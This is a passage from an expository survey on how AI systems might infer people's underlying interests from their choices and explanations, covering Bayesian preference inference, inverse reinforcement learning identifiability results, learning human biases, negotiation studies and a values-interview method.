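| 15-minute train over taxi | 0.622 | 0.269 | 0.698 |
| A second, independent answer of the same kind | 0.622 | 0.269 | 0.843 |

The system can now reconsider the bus, which really takes 20 minutes. If she wants speed, the bus is better than the taxi by a third of a unit, and if she wants quiet, it is worse by one unit. After one answer about the train, the expected advantage of the bus is 0.698 × 0.333 − 0.302 × 1, or about −0.07, so the system should still recommend the taxi. After two such answers, the advantage is about +0.12, and the system should recommend the bus, although she has said she prefers the taxi. The recommendation changes when the probability that she wants speed passes 0.75.

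The second answer provides as much evidence as the first only if the two are independent. If the system repeats its question a minute later, the person will probably repeat the same answer, and the system will learn very little.

The recommendation in this example depends on two assumptions, the list of interests and the relative scale of the two utility functions. She may prefer the train because it stops outside her sister's office, but that possibility is not on the list, so no answer could make it more probable. The scale matters too. If noise on a bus or train lowered her utility by 0.5 instead of 1, the probability of speed after one answer about the train would be slightly lower, at 0.66, but the expected advantage of the bus would be +0.05 instead of −0.07, so the system would recommend the bus one answer earlier. Her answers do not determine which scale is right, and whether more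 choices could settle such questions is a separate problem.

The example also treated her beliefs as known. Suppose instead that the system assigns equal probability to her believing that the bus takes 60 minutes and to her knowing that it takes 20. There are then four combinations, each with a prior probability of 0.25, and her first statement is now informative.

| Interest | Her belief about the bus | Probability that she prefers the taxi | Probability of the combination afterwards |
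|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 60 minutes | 0.731 | 0.28 |
| Speed | 20 minutes | 0.417 | 0.16 |
| Quiet | 60 minutes | 0.731 | 0.28 |
| Quiet | 20 minutes | 0.731 | 0.28 |

The probability that she wants speed falls to 0.44, because a person in a hurry who knew the timetable would probably have chosen the bus. The system could ask her how long she thinks the bus takes, which is easier to answer than what she ultimately wants. It could also tell her that the bus takes 20 minutes and ask whether she still prefers the taxi.

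### Learning beliefs and interests together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents an early model that infers preferences, false beliefs and lapses of self-control at the same time. Its data are the routes people take through a small town to find a meal. Someone who takes a long way round to a vegetarian café may be avoiding the doughnut shop on the direct route, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The model allows for temptation by dividing the utility of a meal by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay before the meal and *k* is the person's impatience. A doughnut therefore becomes much more attractive when the shop is a few steps away.

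In one test, an imaginary person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that ignores temptation infers that the person preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café, because the one trip there looked like a deliberate detour to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, only 54% also judged that the person preferred the café. Their agreement with the model doesn't show that the inference is correct, because the imaginary diner had no real preference to check it against.

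In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One knew the walls were solid. The other believed that a robot leaving through one wall would reappear on the opposite side, and so thought every corner was close to the goal. Each person compared pairs of short paths, judging a path by what the robot achieved on the way and how promising its final position looked. They made different choices because their beliefs differed.

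Marklund and Van Roy fitted the goal and the expectations about what would happen next as separate parts of this judgement. They recovered the same goal from both sets of choices, without assuming that either person's beliefs were correct. They needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is far more than anyone would answer about a grid of 25 squares. Learning was faster when both paths ended on the same square, because expectations about the future then cancelled out. Telling the traveller that the bus takes 20 minutes before asking her to compare it with the taxi would have a similar effect.

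The simulated people also chose exactly as the error model assumed. Real people may not, so the result shows only that the method can separate goals from beliefs when its assumptions hold.

### Several reasons at once

The traveller in the example wanted either speed or quiet. Most people would want some of both, so a system can infer how much weight they give to each. Researchers often test this idea on flight booking. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, and the user has hidden weights for the four. In each round, an assistant sees which of three flights the user prefers and updates its beliefs about the weights. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), the assistant infers such weights from what the user says when asking for a flight, so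 that it can later choose among flights the user has not discussed.

These weights are more useful than a ranking of particular flights, but they are not yet interests. A traveler might weight early departures heavily because they want to be home before a child's bedtime, in which case a later but faster flight could do just as well.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the weights themselves need explaining. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often at the moment of choosing. "Preference" is a thin concept, because it conveys only that one option ranks above another. The reasons behind it usually involve thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, such as health, beauty or helpfulness. They propose modelling a decision in three stages:

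1. **Evaluate.** The person assesses each option by each concept that matters to her. The traveller might consider how fast, how peaceful and how safe each journey would be.
2. **Commensurate.** She works out how much one consideration counts against another, for instance how many extra minutes she would accept for a peaceful ride. She may not be able to settle every trade-off, so the resulting ranking can have gaps.
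3. **Decide.** She picks an option in light of whatever ranking she has reached.

Keeping the stages apart helps with the inconsistent choices that preference purification could not handle. If the traveller takes the taxi on Sundays and the crowded train on Mondays, a single utility function over journeys can fit both choices only if we treat one as a mistake or add the day of the week to the description of each journey. In the three-stage model, her evaluations can stay the same on both days while the trade-off changes, because she has to get to a meeting on Mondays. A system that had learned this would infer that she finds the train unpleasant even when she takes it.

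Evaluations are harder to model than features a sensor can measure, such as how loud a bus is. To judge whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what the person affected was trying to do and whether the action advanced that goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information to teach a system such concepts. They suggest that language models, which have learned roughly how people use evaluative words, could supply approximate meanings within a more structured model of how people decide.

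Their proposal is a framework, and they report no experiment that tests it. They accept that people often act from habit without going through the stages, though one can still make sense of a habit in light of the person's values. The proposal explains well why a ranking loses information, but a system that used it would have to infer more from the same choices: the concepts, the trade-offs and the rule for deciding.

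### How people read each other's motives

People face a version of this problem whenever they decide whom to trust. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied how people solve it, using games in which a chooser picks one of two ways to allot points to herself and another player, who has no say. Suppose she picks 3 points each over 3 for herself and 1 for the other player. She may be generous, or she may dislike being ahead. A second choice can help show which, if the options are 3 points each or 3 for herself and 5 for the other player. A generous person would pick the second option, but someone who only dislikes being ahead would have no reason to prefer either.

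Stanley and colleagues model an observer who starts with a range of beliefs about how much weight the chooser gives to her own points, the other player's points, being behind and being ahead. After each choice, the observer uses the choice formula and Bayes' rule to shift belief towards the weights that made that choice likely. In simulations, the observers' estimates of how much choosers cared about the other player correlated at 0.89 with the true values after 24 rounds.

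In the first experiment, 83 people watched four computer characters make choices and predicted what each would choose next. Each character had fixed motives, such as caring only about its own points or wanting the other player to do badly. Stanley and colleagues then compared how well several models matched the participants' predictions. The models used just two weights, one for a character's own points and one for the other player's.

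| Model of the observer | Error in matching participants' predictions |
|---|---|
| Updates beliefs over a continuous range of motives | 5,811 |
| Updates beliefs over a few fixed types of person (best version found) | About 8,470 |
| Keeps its first beliefs and never learns | 10,684 |
| Relies only on the last choice it saw | 12,058 |
| Guesses at random | 13,272 |

The researchers tried more than 15,000 ways of sorting people into a few types, and none came close to the continuous model. Participants seem to have treated motives as something people have to varying degrees.

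In the second experiment, 73 students played with one another and took turns choosing and predicting. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 utility functions to see which best described the results. The best-fitting function had separate terms for one's own points, the other player's points, being behind and being ahead. Most choosers gave positive weight to a stranger's points but about nine times as much to their own. They also disliked being ahead more than being behind, but the predictors initially expected the opposite. An observer with that expectation would tend to misread a stranger's first few choices, even if it updated carefully afterwards.

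The study is good evidence that people combine earlier beliefs with new choices in roughly the way the model describes, but weaker evidence that the same method would find the interests behind everyday preferences. Both players could see all the points at stake, so the chooser had no false beliefs about her options. The games also excluded reputation, retaliation and social norms by design, and outside the laboratory any of these might be the real reason for a generous choice.

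### Goals misstated through false expectations

People who give instructions to a machine often have false beliefs, especially about what the machine can do. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, AAAI 2024) describes a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The quickest way to obey is to use the stale leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good tea but didn't say so, because she expected the robot to climb a ladder and fetch the good leaves from the top. She even gave it a plan with those steps. The robot can't follow the plan because it can't climb ladders, but the plan is still evidence of what she wants.

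Their method assumes that the robot knows what the user believes about it. It then works as follows:

1. The robot simulates her plan in the world as she imagines it and lists everything that would be true at the end. There would be tea, the leaves would be good, and the robot would have used the ladder. Her real goal must be somewhere on this list.
2. If the robot can bring about everything on the list by some other route, it does so without asking anything.
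3. If it can't, it estimates how likely each item is to be part of her goal. An item is more likely if it explains the effort in her plan. Nobody would send a robot up a ladder for leaves within easy reach, so wanting good leaves would help to explain the ladder.
4. It asks about single items, starting with those whose answers should be most useful. It stops once it has a plan that covers everything she might still want, or knows that her goal is impossible.

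The probability in the third step is another version of the choice formula. It is proportional to exp(−β × gap), where the gap is the difference in length between her plan and the shortest plan that would achieve both her stated goal and that item.

The robot has to ask specific questions. If it asks whether the user minds if it doesn't use the ladder, she can answer at once. Asking "Is tea all you want?" would fail, because she would say yes without considering the leaves, and she would never think to specify that the tea should contain water. In the tea example, the robot needed 4.2 questions on average.

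Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, running each one ten times. They removed one condition from each goal to represent what the user forgot to mention, and changed the problem's rules to represent her false beliefs. They compared the number of questions the method required with the number required by a simple robot that asks about every item on the list.

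| Type of problem | Problems solved without a question | Average questions in the others | Questions from the simple robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0 of 5 | 2.6 to 7.3 | 3 to 8 |
| Driving and delivery | 4 of 5 | 14.1 | 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14.0 | 24 and 25 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 9.8 to 10.8 | 12 |
| Planetary rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 | 55 |

The method needed no questions in 13 of the 25 problems. In those cases the robot reproduced everything the user expected, without finding out which items she cared about. That is safe when the extra conditions add no work, but it could waste effort on details that were only side effects of her plan. The method saved very few questions in the stacking problems, where the lists were short.

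The users were simulated and always answered correctly, and the robot knew exactly what they believed. The results therefore show how much a system can gain from knowing someone's false beliefs, but not how it could discover them. The method also doesn't infer why the user has her goal. It can establish that she wants good leaves, but not whether she likes good tea herself or wants to serve it to a guest. If the guest drinks only coffee, the robot could have offered something better.

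In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) extend the approach to systems that maximise a reward. Their example shows why correcting a person's reward function may not be enough. A machine can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and it can do nothing afterwards. Its supervisor wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches. She can reward only the pressing of a switch, so she rewards the wrong one, and a reward for pressing the right one would look like a mistake to her. No single reward function works both in the world as she imagines it and in the real one, but her expectation that the machine will end up in the safe state makes sense in both. For the same reason, the system in the taxi example gave utilities to minutes and noise rather than to taxis and buses.

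### Inference from ordinary requests

Outside small examples, a system can't list every interest and belief a person might have and calculate a probability for each. *MindZero* (2026) instead describes training a language model to propose a few hypotheses about a user's goals and beliefs, with a probability for each, without working through Bayes' rule explicitly.

Current language models can often infer interests from preferences when asked to, but may not use those inferences when simply asked for help. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, give the example of a programmer who sees an error message about a missing software package and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, a separate set-up with its own packages, so reinstalling it will not help. The agent can get the program working only if it realises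 that the request rests on a false belief and switches to the right environment.

Users' requests often seem to omit or misstate what their task requires. In an exploratory analysis of real coding conversations, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. AI agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases.

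The researchers then built 390 test scenarios in software, education, culture and personal preferences, each with a request based on a false belief. They gave six models the same scenarios in two ways. In one, they only asked the model to help. In the other, they told it to first infer what the user believed and what sort of person the user was, and then use this in its solution. The second approach improved most results. The average solution score rose by about 13 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 12 for the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. Most models did better on software and culture than on education and personal preferences, where there is less general knowledge to reveal that a user is mistaken.

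A language model wrote the users' beliefs and requests, and another graded the solutions, though human graders agreed with its scores 83% of the time. A more serious limitation is that every scenario contained a false belief. A model that always treated the user's beliefs as suspect would have had an advantage, and the test does not measure how often such a model would wrongly correct someone like a traveller who knows the timetable and still wants the taxi.

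## Can observed choices settle which interest lies behind them?

Every evening a woman gets into the lift at her office and presses the button marked B. Three explanations fit what she does: she wants to get to her car in the basement, as an observer would assume; she likes pressing B; or she doesn't care where she goes and presses B out of habit. Watching her in the same lift for another year would not show which explanation is right. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the data could, in principle, single out one of the candidate explanations.

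Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, raised this problem for systems that infer someone's goals from her actions. They assumed that she acts optimally and looked for a reward function, a rule that scores each step, under which her behaviour would earn the highest total. Many reward functions meet this condition, a problem they called degeneracy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that if every step scores zero, all behaviour is equally good, so whatever she does is optimal.

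Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose among the candidate reward functions. They favoured functions under which the observed behaviour scores far higher than the alternatives, and functions that keep the scores small. The first rule excludes the all-zero answer, but it is a convention rather than evidence about the person, and it will make a weak preference look strong.

The problem remains even if we assume occasional random errors, as the choice formula in the taxi example did. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, shows how to build a spurious explanation that always fits. The method scores each act by the natural logarithm of how often the person does it. If the woman presses B on 90% of evenings and G on the other 10%, B scores −0.11 and G scores −2.30. Putting these scores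 into the choice formula gives back 90% and 10% exactly, though the explanation doesn't involve the car.

This is one member of a whole family. Take any reward function *r* that fits, and give each situation *s* an arbitrary number *h*(*s*). The following reward function then fits equally well:

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + δ × E[*h*(next situation)] − *h*(*s*)

Here *a* is the act and δ is how much the person values the next period relative to this one. She gives back on leaving a situation whatever extra she gained on entering it, so her best course of action stays the same. But the new scores depend on where each act currently leads. If the building's manager relabels the buttons so that P goes to the basement, a system that attributed the car's value to pressing B will send her to the wrong floor.

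### A goal and a way of pursuing it

So far we have assumed that the woman is good at getting what she wants, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They treat behaviour as the result of a goal and a "planner", which is everything that turns the goal into action, including the person's beliefs, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the goal and the planner from it.

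They illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and has to call or fold. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent, Bob, beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Calling makes sense for either goal, even though the two are opposites.

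Both versions of Alice are sensible planners. If we also allow planners that aren't sensible, many more explanations fit her choices. Suppose Alice always calls with strong hands and folds weak ones.

| What she wants | How she pursues it | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | Sensibly | Better advice on the odds |
| To lose money to Bob | As badly as possible, always choosing the move that serves her goal worst | Advice to fold strong hands and call with weak ones |
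| Nothing | She would play like this whatever she wanted | Nothing in particular |
| To make exactly these moves | By doing whatever satisfies her at once | Leaving her alone |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour does not rule out any goal. Their one-line proof pairs an arbitrary goal with a planner that produces Alice's actual play whatever the goal is, so the pair fits her behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows what Alice would do in every situation, so more data would not help. Using an earlier result, they add that whatever an assistant does, there is some goal for which it falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible assistant would.

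### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

The second row of the table looks absurd, and an obvious reply is that scientists constantly face rival theories that fit the same data and choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann take this reply seriously. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner, and then argue as follows:

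1. Every explanation that fits contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, since one only has to run the planner on the goal. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. Some perverse explanations are hardly longer than that. Given a description of Alice's play, one short instruction turns it into "she plays like this whatever she wants", and another turns it into "she wants to play exactly like this". These are therefore among the simplest explanations available.
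3. Any explanation can be turned into its opposite by reversing the goal and making the planner pursue it as badly as it previously pursued it well. This takes only a couple of extra instructions, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.
4. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how far people go wrong and when. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include details like these.

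The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express the instructions briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. A realistic explanation therefore includes choices that the behaviour does not determine. But the appeal to simplicity fails even without this step, because the third step already leaves an assistant unable to tell whether Alice wants to win or lose.

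Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the perverse explanations about as simple as before. Requiring the goal and the planner to be similarly complex would exclude the last two rows of the table, but one could construct other perverse explanations that split the complexity more evenly.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. They compare this with Hume's argument that one cannot derive an ought from an is, but the comparison fits only some of the assumptions. Whether Alice wants to win is a fact about her mind, even if her play cannot reveal it. Joe ate cake and later regretted it, and it is less clear that any fact about him would show that eating it was a mistake.

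Evidence from inside Alice's head could help with claims of the first kind. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine two versions of her as a computer program. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who read the code could tell the two versions apart if they knew what each variable stood for. It would be much harder to work out what the contents of a human brain stand for.

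### Learning people's biases from data

A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated the work. But a system that assumes she is just impatient might infer that she enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that she can write it again. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show the danger of assuming the wrong bias, and tests whether a system could instead learn a person's biases from her behaviour.

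Because of the theorem, the researchers had to add assumptions. The first is psychological: a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough on its own, since the same choices could come from someone who consistently pursues the opposite goal badly. They therefore also assumed either that the system knows what the person wants in some tasks and can learn from those how she goes wrong, or that she is close to optimal.

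The experiment simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some were impatient, some were overconfident, and half also made random errors. The scores below show how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect if it pursued the goals the system had inferred.

| What the system assumed | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| People are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
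| People make only random errors | 79.7% |
| Biases are unknown, but goals are known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Biases are unknown, but people are close to rational | 86.4% |
| Biases are unknown, with no starting assumption about rationality | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but it lost some accuracy because the system needed a neural network that could only approximate planning. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the two learning methods scored about 87% and 86%.

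The system in the last row, which had no starting assumption, predicted people's moves fairly well. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72% of a perfectly rational person's moves, compared with 64% for the system that started from rationality. Yet it got what people wanted almost entirely wrong, so predicting moves well is poor evidence that a system has found the right interest.

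One of the two extra assumptions, that the system knows someone's goal in some tasks, relies on a fact about her that the system did not get from her choices. This can be quite safe. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and then inferred what they believed about where to serve. The other assumption, that people are close to optimal, makes the system attribute as little behaviour as possible to error. That rules out an Alice who is trying to lose. It helps much less with someone like Joe, since choosing cake is close to optimal if he values small pleasures and a modest lapse if he doesn't.

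### Assuming that people use limited minds sensibly

Another reply is that many apparent biases are sensible ways of saving effort. On this view, known as resource rationality, people choose well given their limited time, attention and memory. If so, a system could work out which shortcuts a person would take to pursue each possible goal, then infer which goal best explains her choices.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind for driving. The driver plans using only some of the objects on the road. She weighs the quality of her plan against the number of objects she must keep in mind, and she also has habits, such as overlooking ice. The researchers simulated 100 trips by a driver with this habit and analyzed them with a standard method that assumes drivers notice everything. Under that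 assumption, only a liking for ice could explain her route. The method's best attempt sometimes failed to reach the destination, and it mostly crossed the first of two icy patches, although the driver had crossed both about equally often. A wrong assumption about how people think can therefore show up as a poor fit, as long as the system considers only a limited range of planners.

Banerjee and colleagues also recovered the attentional habits of 215 simulated drivers in road scenes taken from real traffic, using about 12 minutes of driving for each. But they gave the system the drivers' goals, so it inferred only the habits. The theorem is about inferring both together, which they leave to future work. In a simpler version of the task, a habit of overlooking parked cars was hard to detect because the penalty for hitting one was high enough to outweigh the habit.

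Resource rationality combines a factual claim about how much effort thinking takes with the standard that a shortcut is not a mistake if the effort it saves outweighs what is lost by choosing less carefully. This standard rules out the perverse versions of Alice, but the effect of that effort on a choice may be hard to separate from the effect of the person's goal. Suppose a shopper buys the first kettle she sees. She may not care which kettle she gets, or she may care but find comparing them tiresome. Only in the second case would she be grateful for an assistant that compared them for her.

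Armstrong and Mindermann object that many biases look sensible only in the environment in which humans evolved, and that working out what was sensible there means treating people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's. People's use of contraception shows that these goals differ. The objection is a reason not to explain every bias this way, but it has less force against a model of what a driver can attend to on a particular road.

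### Watching more varied choices

Relabelling the lift buttons would provide a new kind of evidence about why the woman presses B. If she switches to P, she was probably after her car. If she keeps pressing B, she may just like pressing B. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a person's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines her reward function up to a constant, provided she chooses according to the usual formula and has the same reward function in both.

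The result depends on the formula. A woman who presses B on the first day after the change may not have read the new labels, or her hand may have moved before she thought. The formula doesn't allow for either possibility, so the system would infer that she likes B. Varied choices can help us distinguish between her possible goals once we have decided what her errors look like. We can't base that decision on her choices alone, because for each new environment we can always describe a planner that produces whatever she does there.

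Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *From Observation to Intervention* that an error can go undetected in behaviour indefinitely. They model someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose a café serves a good meal on 80% of visits, but one customer registers only half of the good meals as good, so the café seems good to her 40% of the time. Her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an accurate customer whose café really is good 40% of the time, so no method that uses only their choices can reliably tell which of them is biased.

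Learning that most people like the meals 80% of the time would not settle the matter either. The customer may be failing to notice good food, or she may be harder to please than most. In the first case an assistant might encourage her to pay more attention, and in the second it should find her a better café.

Intervening can reveal some biases. A person with confirmation bias discounts results that contradict what she expects. Biechy and colleagues prove that if she is already confident in an option, a long enough run of bad results will reveal the bias, because an unbiased person would give up, while she will carry on. The test fails for the café customer, who registers bad meals as accurately as anyone else. The test also requires someone to give people bad results on purpose.

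Biased choices can even be more informative than rational ones. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards she values more, so an observer can't infer her preference from her route. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she wants. But the observer can learn from this only if he knows she is an optimist.

### People who are still learning what they like

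The methods described so far mostly treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before finding that she likes thrillers, so her early choices are a poor guide to her tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may choose in any way, as long as her average loss from not always picking her best option shrinks towards zero. A noisy learner follows the usual choice formula, using estimates of how much she will like each option, and these estimates approach the true values.

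| What the observer wants to learn | No-regret learner | Noisy learner |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is best for her to choose | Possible | Open, conjectured possible |
| How likely the choice formula makes each option | Impossible | Open, conjectured possible |
| How much she values every option | Impossible | Possible |

The positive result for the no-regret learner is almost trivial. The observer assumes that the learner's most recent choice is her favourite. If values run from 0 to 1, the total loss from acting on this guess is at most one unit more than the limit on the learner's own loss.

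One example proves the impossibility. Suppose a viewer watches a thriller every night. She may like thrillers, comedies and westerns equally, or she may like only thrillers. Her choices are identical in both cases and she has no regrets in either, so any estimate of her tastes from those choices must be badly wrong in at least one case, and observing her for longer doesn't reduce the error.

A noisy learner reveals more because she keeps choosing things she likes less. If β is 1 and she settles into thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, the observer can invert the choice formula to find that thrillers are better than comedies by log(60/30), or 0.69, and comedies are better than westerns by log(30/10), or 1.10. The guarantee applies only once she has tried everything. It weakens if she rarely chooses some options, though the conjectured bounds would not.

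These proofs concern idealised learners, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their noisy learner does not capture the limits of real human reasoning. They also assume that the learner has one fixed set of values and gets better at pursuing it, so the later choices become the standard for judging the earlier ones. If a viewer used to love westerns and has grown tired of them, her record could look the same as that of someone still learning to choose what she likes, but her early choices would not have been mistakes.

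### When the ambiguity matters

As long as the service has plenty of thrillers, it can recommend one without knowing how the viewer feels about westerns, because a thriller fits every explanation of her choices except those that treat her viewing as a mistake. If the service loses its thrillers, the right recommendation depends on which explanation is correct. A western will do if she likes everything equally, but if she likes only thrillers, she may prefer to cancel her subscription.

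Some ambiguity never matters for one person's choices. Doubling all the scores in a reward function, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best option unchanged. But scale matters when a system averages over several possible interests, as in the taxi example.

The perverse explanations of Alice's poker playing also differ in how badly they could distort an assistant's advice. If she wants nothing, she has no objection to any advice, so the assistant can safely ignore that possibility. If she wants to lose, the right advice is the opposite of what it would be if she wanted to win. An assistant that gave those two possibilities equal weight would have no reason to recommend anything.

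Economists face the same issue when they predict the effects of a policy nobody has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated people's preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and used them to simulate other rates. Two reward functions that fit the existing data equally well can lead to different predictions about a new rate. But some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits, and researchers can rely on those without knowing which function is correct.

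An assistant could apply the same test by checking whether all the explanations it still considers plausible recommend the same act. If they don't, more observations of the same kind won't help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states this as a proposition. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same record of a person's behaviour, but she prefers a different act in each. A method that uses only the record has the same chance of choosing a given act in both worlds, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A reliable statement from her could distinguish the two worlds. Asking the woman in the lift where she is going would be enough, if she knows and is willing to say.

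## Do people's own explanations reveal their interests?

The woman in the lift could say that she was going to her car. Other people may find it harder to explain themselves. A negotiator may expect the other side to use her answer against her. A voter may have strong views without having worked out why. A shopper may sincerely give a reason that didn't affect what she bought.

### Negotiators who expect opposed interests

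The librarian found out what the two readers wanted by asking. Negotiators often don't ask, because they think they already know. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) found that most negotiators start out assuming that the other side's interests are completely opposed to their own. They distinguish the fixed-sum error, in which a negotiator assumes that one side's gain on an issue is the other's loss, from the incompatibility error, in which she sees a conflict over something both sides want.

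An invented example shows how much people can lose through these mistakes. A candidate and an employer are negotiating over extra holiday, help with moving costs and which office she will work in. The holiday is worth 40 points to her, and refusing it is worth 10 to the employer. Help with moving costs is worth 10 to her, and refusing it is worth 40 to the employer. Each would gain 20 points if she worked in the north office, but each thinks the other prefers the south. If they meet halfway on an issue, each side gets half the points it could have gained on that issue.

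| Agreement | Candidate | Employer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They meet halfway on everything | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| She gets the holiday, pays her own moving costs and works in the north office | 60 | 60 | 120 |

Meeting halfway looks fair, but it loses 50 of the 120 points they could have had.

Real negotiators make both mistakes. Thompson and Hastie found that a substantial number settled for a poor compromise when their interests were completely compatible. Negotiators who understood the other side better got better results, and those who gained that understanding early earned more than those who gained it late. Another paper by Thompson and Hastie (1990) suggests that false beliefs need not hold beginners back if they discover early that those beliefs are wrong.

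In *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments in which two people could both have done better by choosing another option. According to Thompson's textbook *The Mind and Heart of the Negotiator*, people in these experiments overlooked a compatible issue about 50% of the time and settled on the worse option about 20% of the time. These figures count failures and don't measure how much of the possible gain people lost. Thompson and Hrebec also report that people sometimes accept the worse option even when they realise their interests are compatible, so knowing about interests isn't always enough to prevent a bad agreement.

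Talking about interests usually helps negotiators. When experimenters told them either to reveal their own interests or to ask about the other side's, they judged each other more accurately and reached better joint agreements, even if only one of the pair received the instruction. But in experiments like these, the experimenter usually gives people their priorities as a table of points. The results therefore show that people gain by sharing interests they already know about, but not how well people know their interests without such a table.

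Negotiators can also have good reasons to keep quiet. *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* found in experiments that revealing their preferences put negotiators at a disadvantage. In *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation* (1997), pairs with cooperative motives exchanged information while working toward a settlement, but individualistic pairs shared little.

Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, studied how people who do not trust each other can reach joint gains by making offers that cover several issues at once. If a job candidate turns down a package that covers moving costs and accepts one with extra holiday, the employer learns which matters more to her without her explaining it.

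### An interview about values

Outside the laboratory, people have to work out their priorities for themselves, and a good interviewer might help. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a language model as the interviewer. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, aims to find out which values should guide an AI system's answers to difficult questions.

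They define a value as a set of criteria that a person attends to when making a certain kind of choice, and that matter to her for more than instrumental reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may look for a place that is open and intimate enough for a proper talk. She cherishes only the intimacy, so only that criterion can be part of a value. Values in this sense are narrower than interests. The patient who wanted to be well by Friday had an interest in recovering in time, but a quick recovery may have mattered to her only because of the interview.

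The method has five steps:

1. **Interview.** The participant picks one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT and says what the answer should take into account. One is from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one is from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one is about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asks what good thing the rule is there to protect. It may also ask about a similar choice in her own life, or what someone she admires would pay attention to.
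2. **Values card.** GPT-4 summarises the value on a card with a title, a short description and a list of things to attend to. A card called "Igniting Curiosity", for instance, lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. The participant can ask for changes.
3. **Merging.** Before showing her a card, the system checks whether an earlier participant's card seems to express the same value. If so, it shows her the earlier card and asks how well it represents what she cares about.
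4. **Votes.** GPT-4 writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another. The participant reads three of these and says whether each person became wiser. "Wiser" has a particular meaning here. One value is wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, for example because it makes clear what was important about the other all along.
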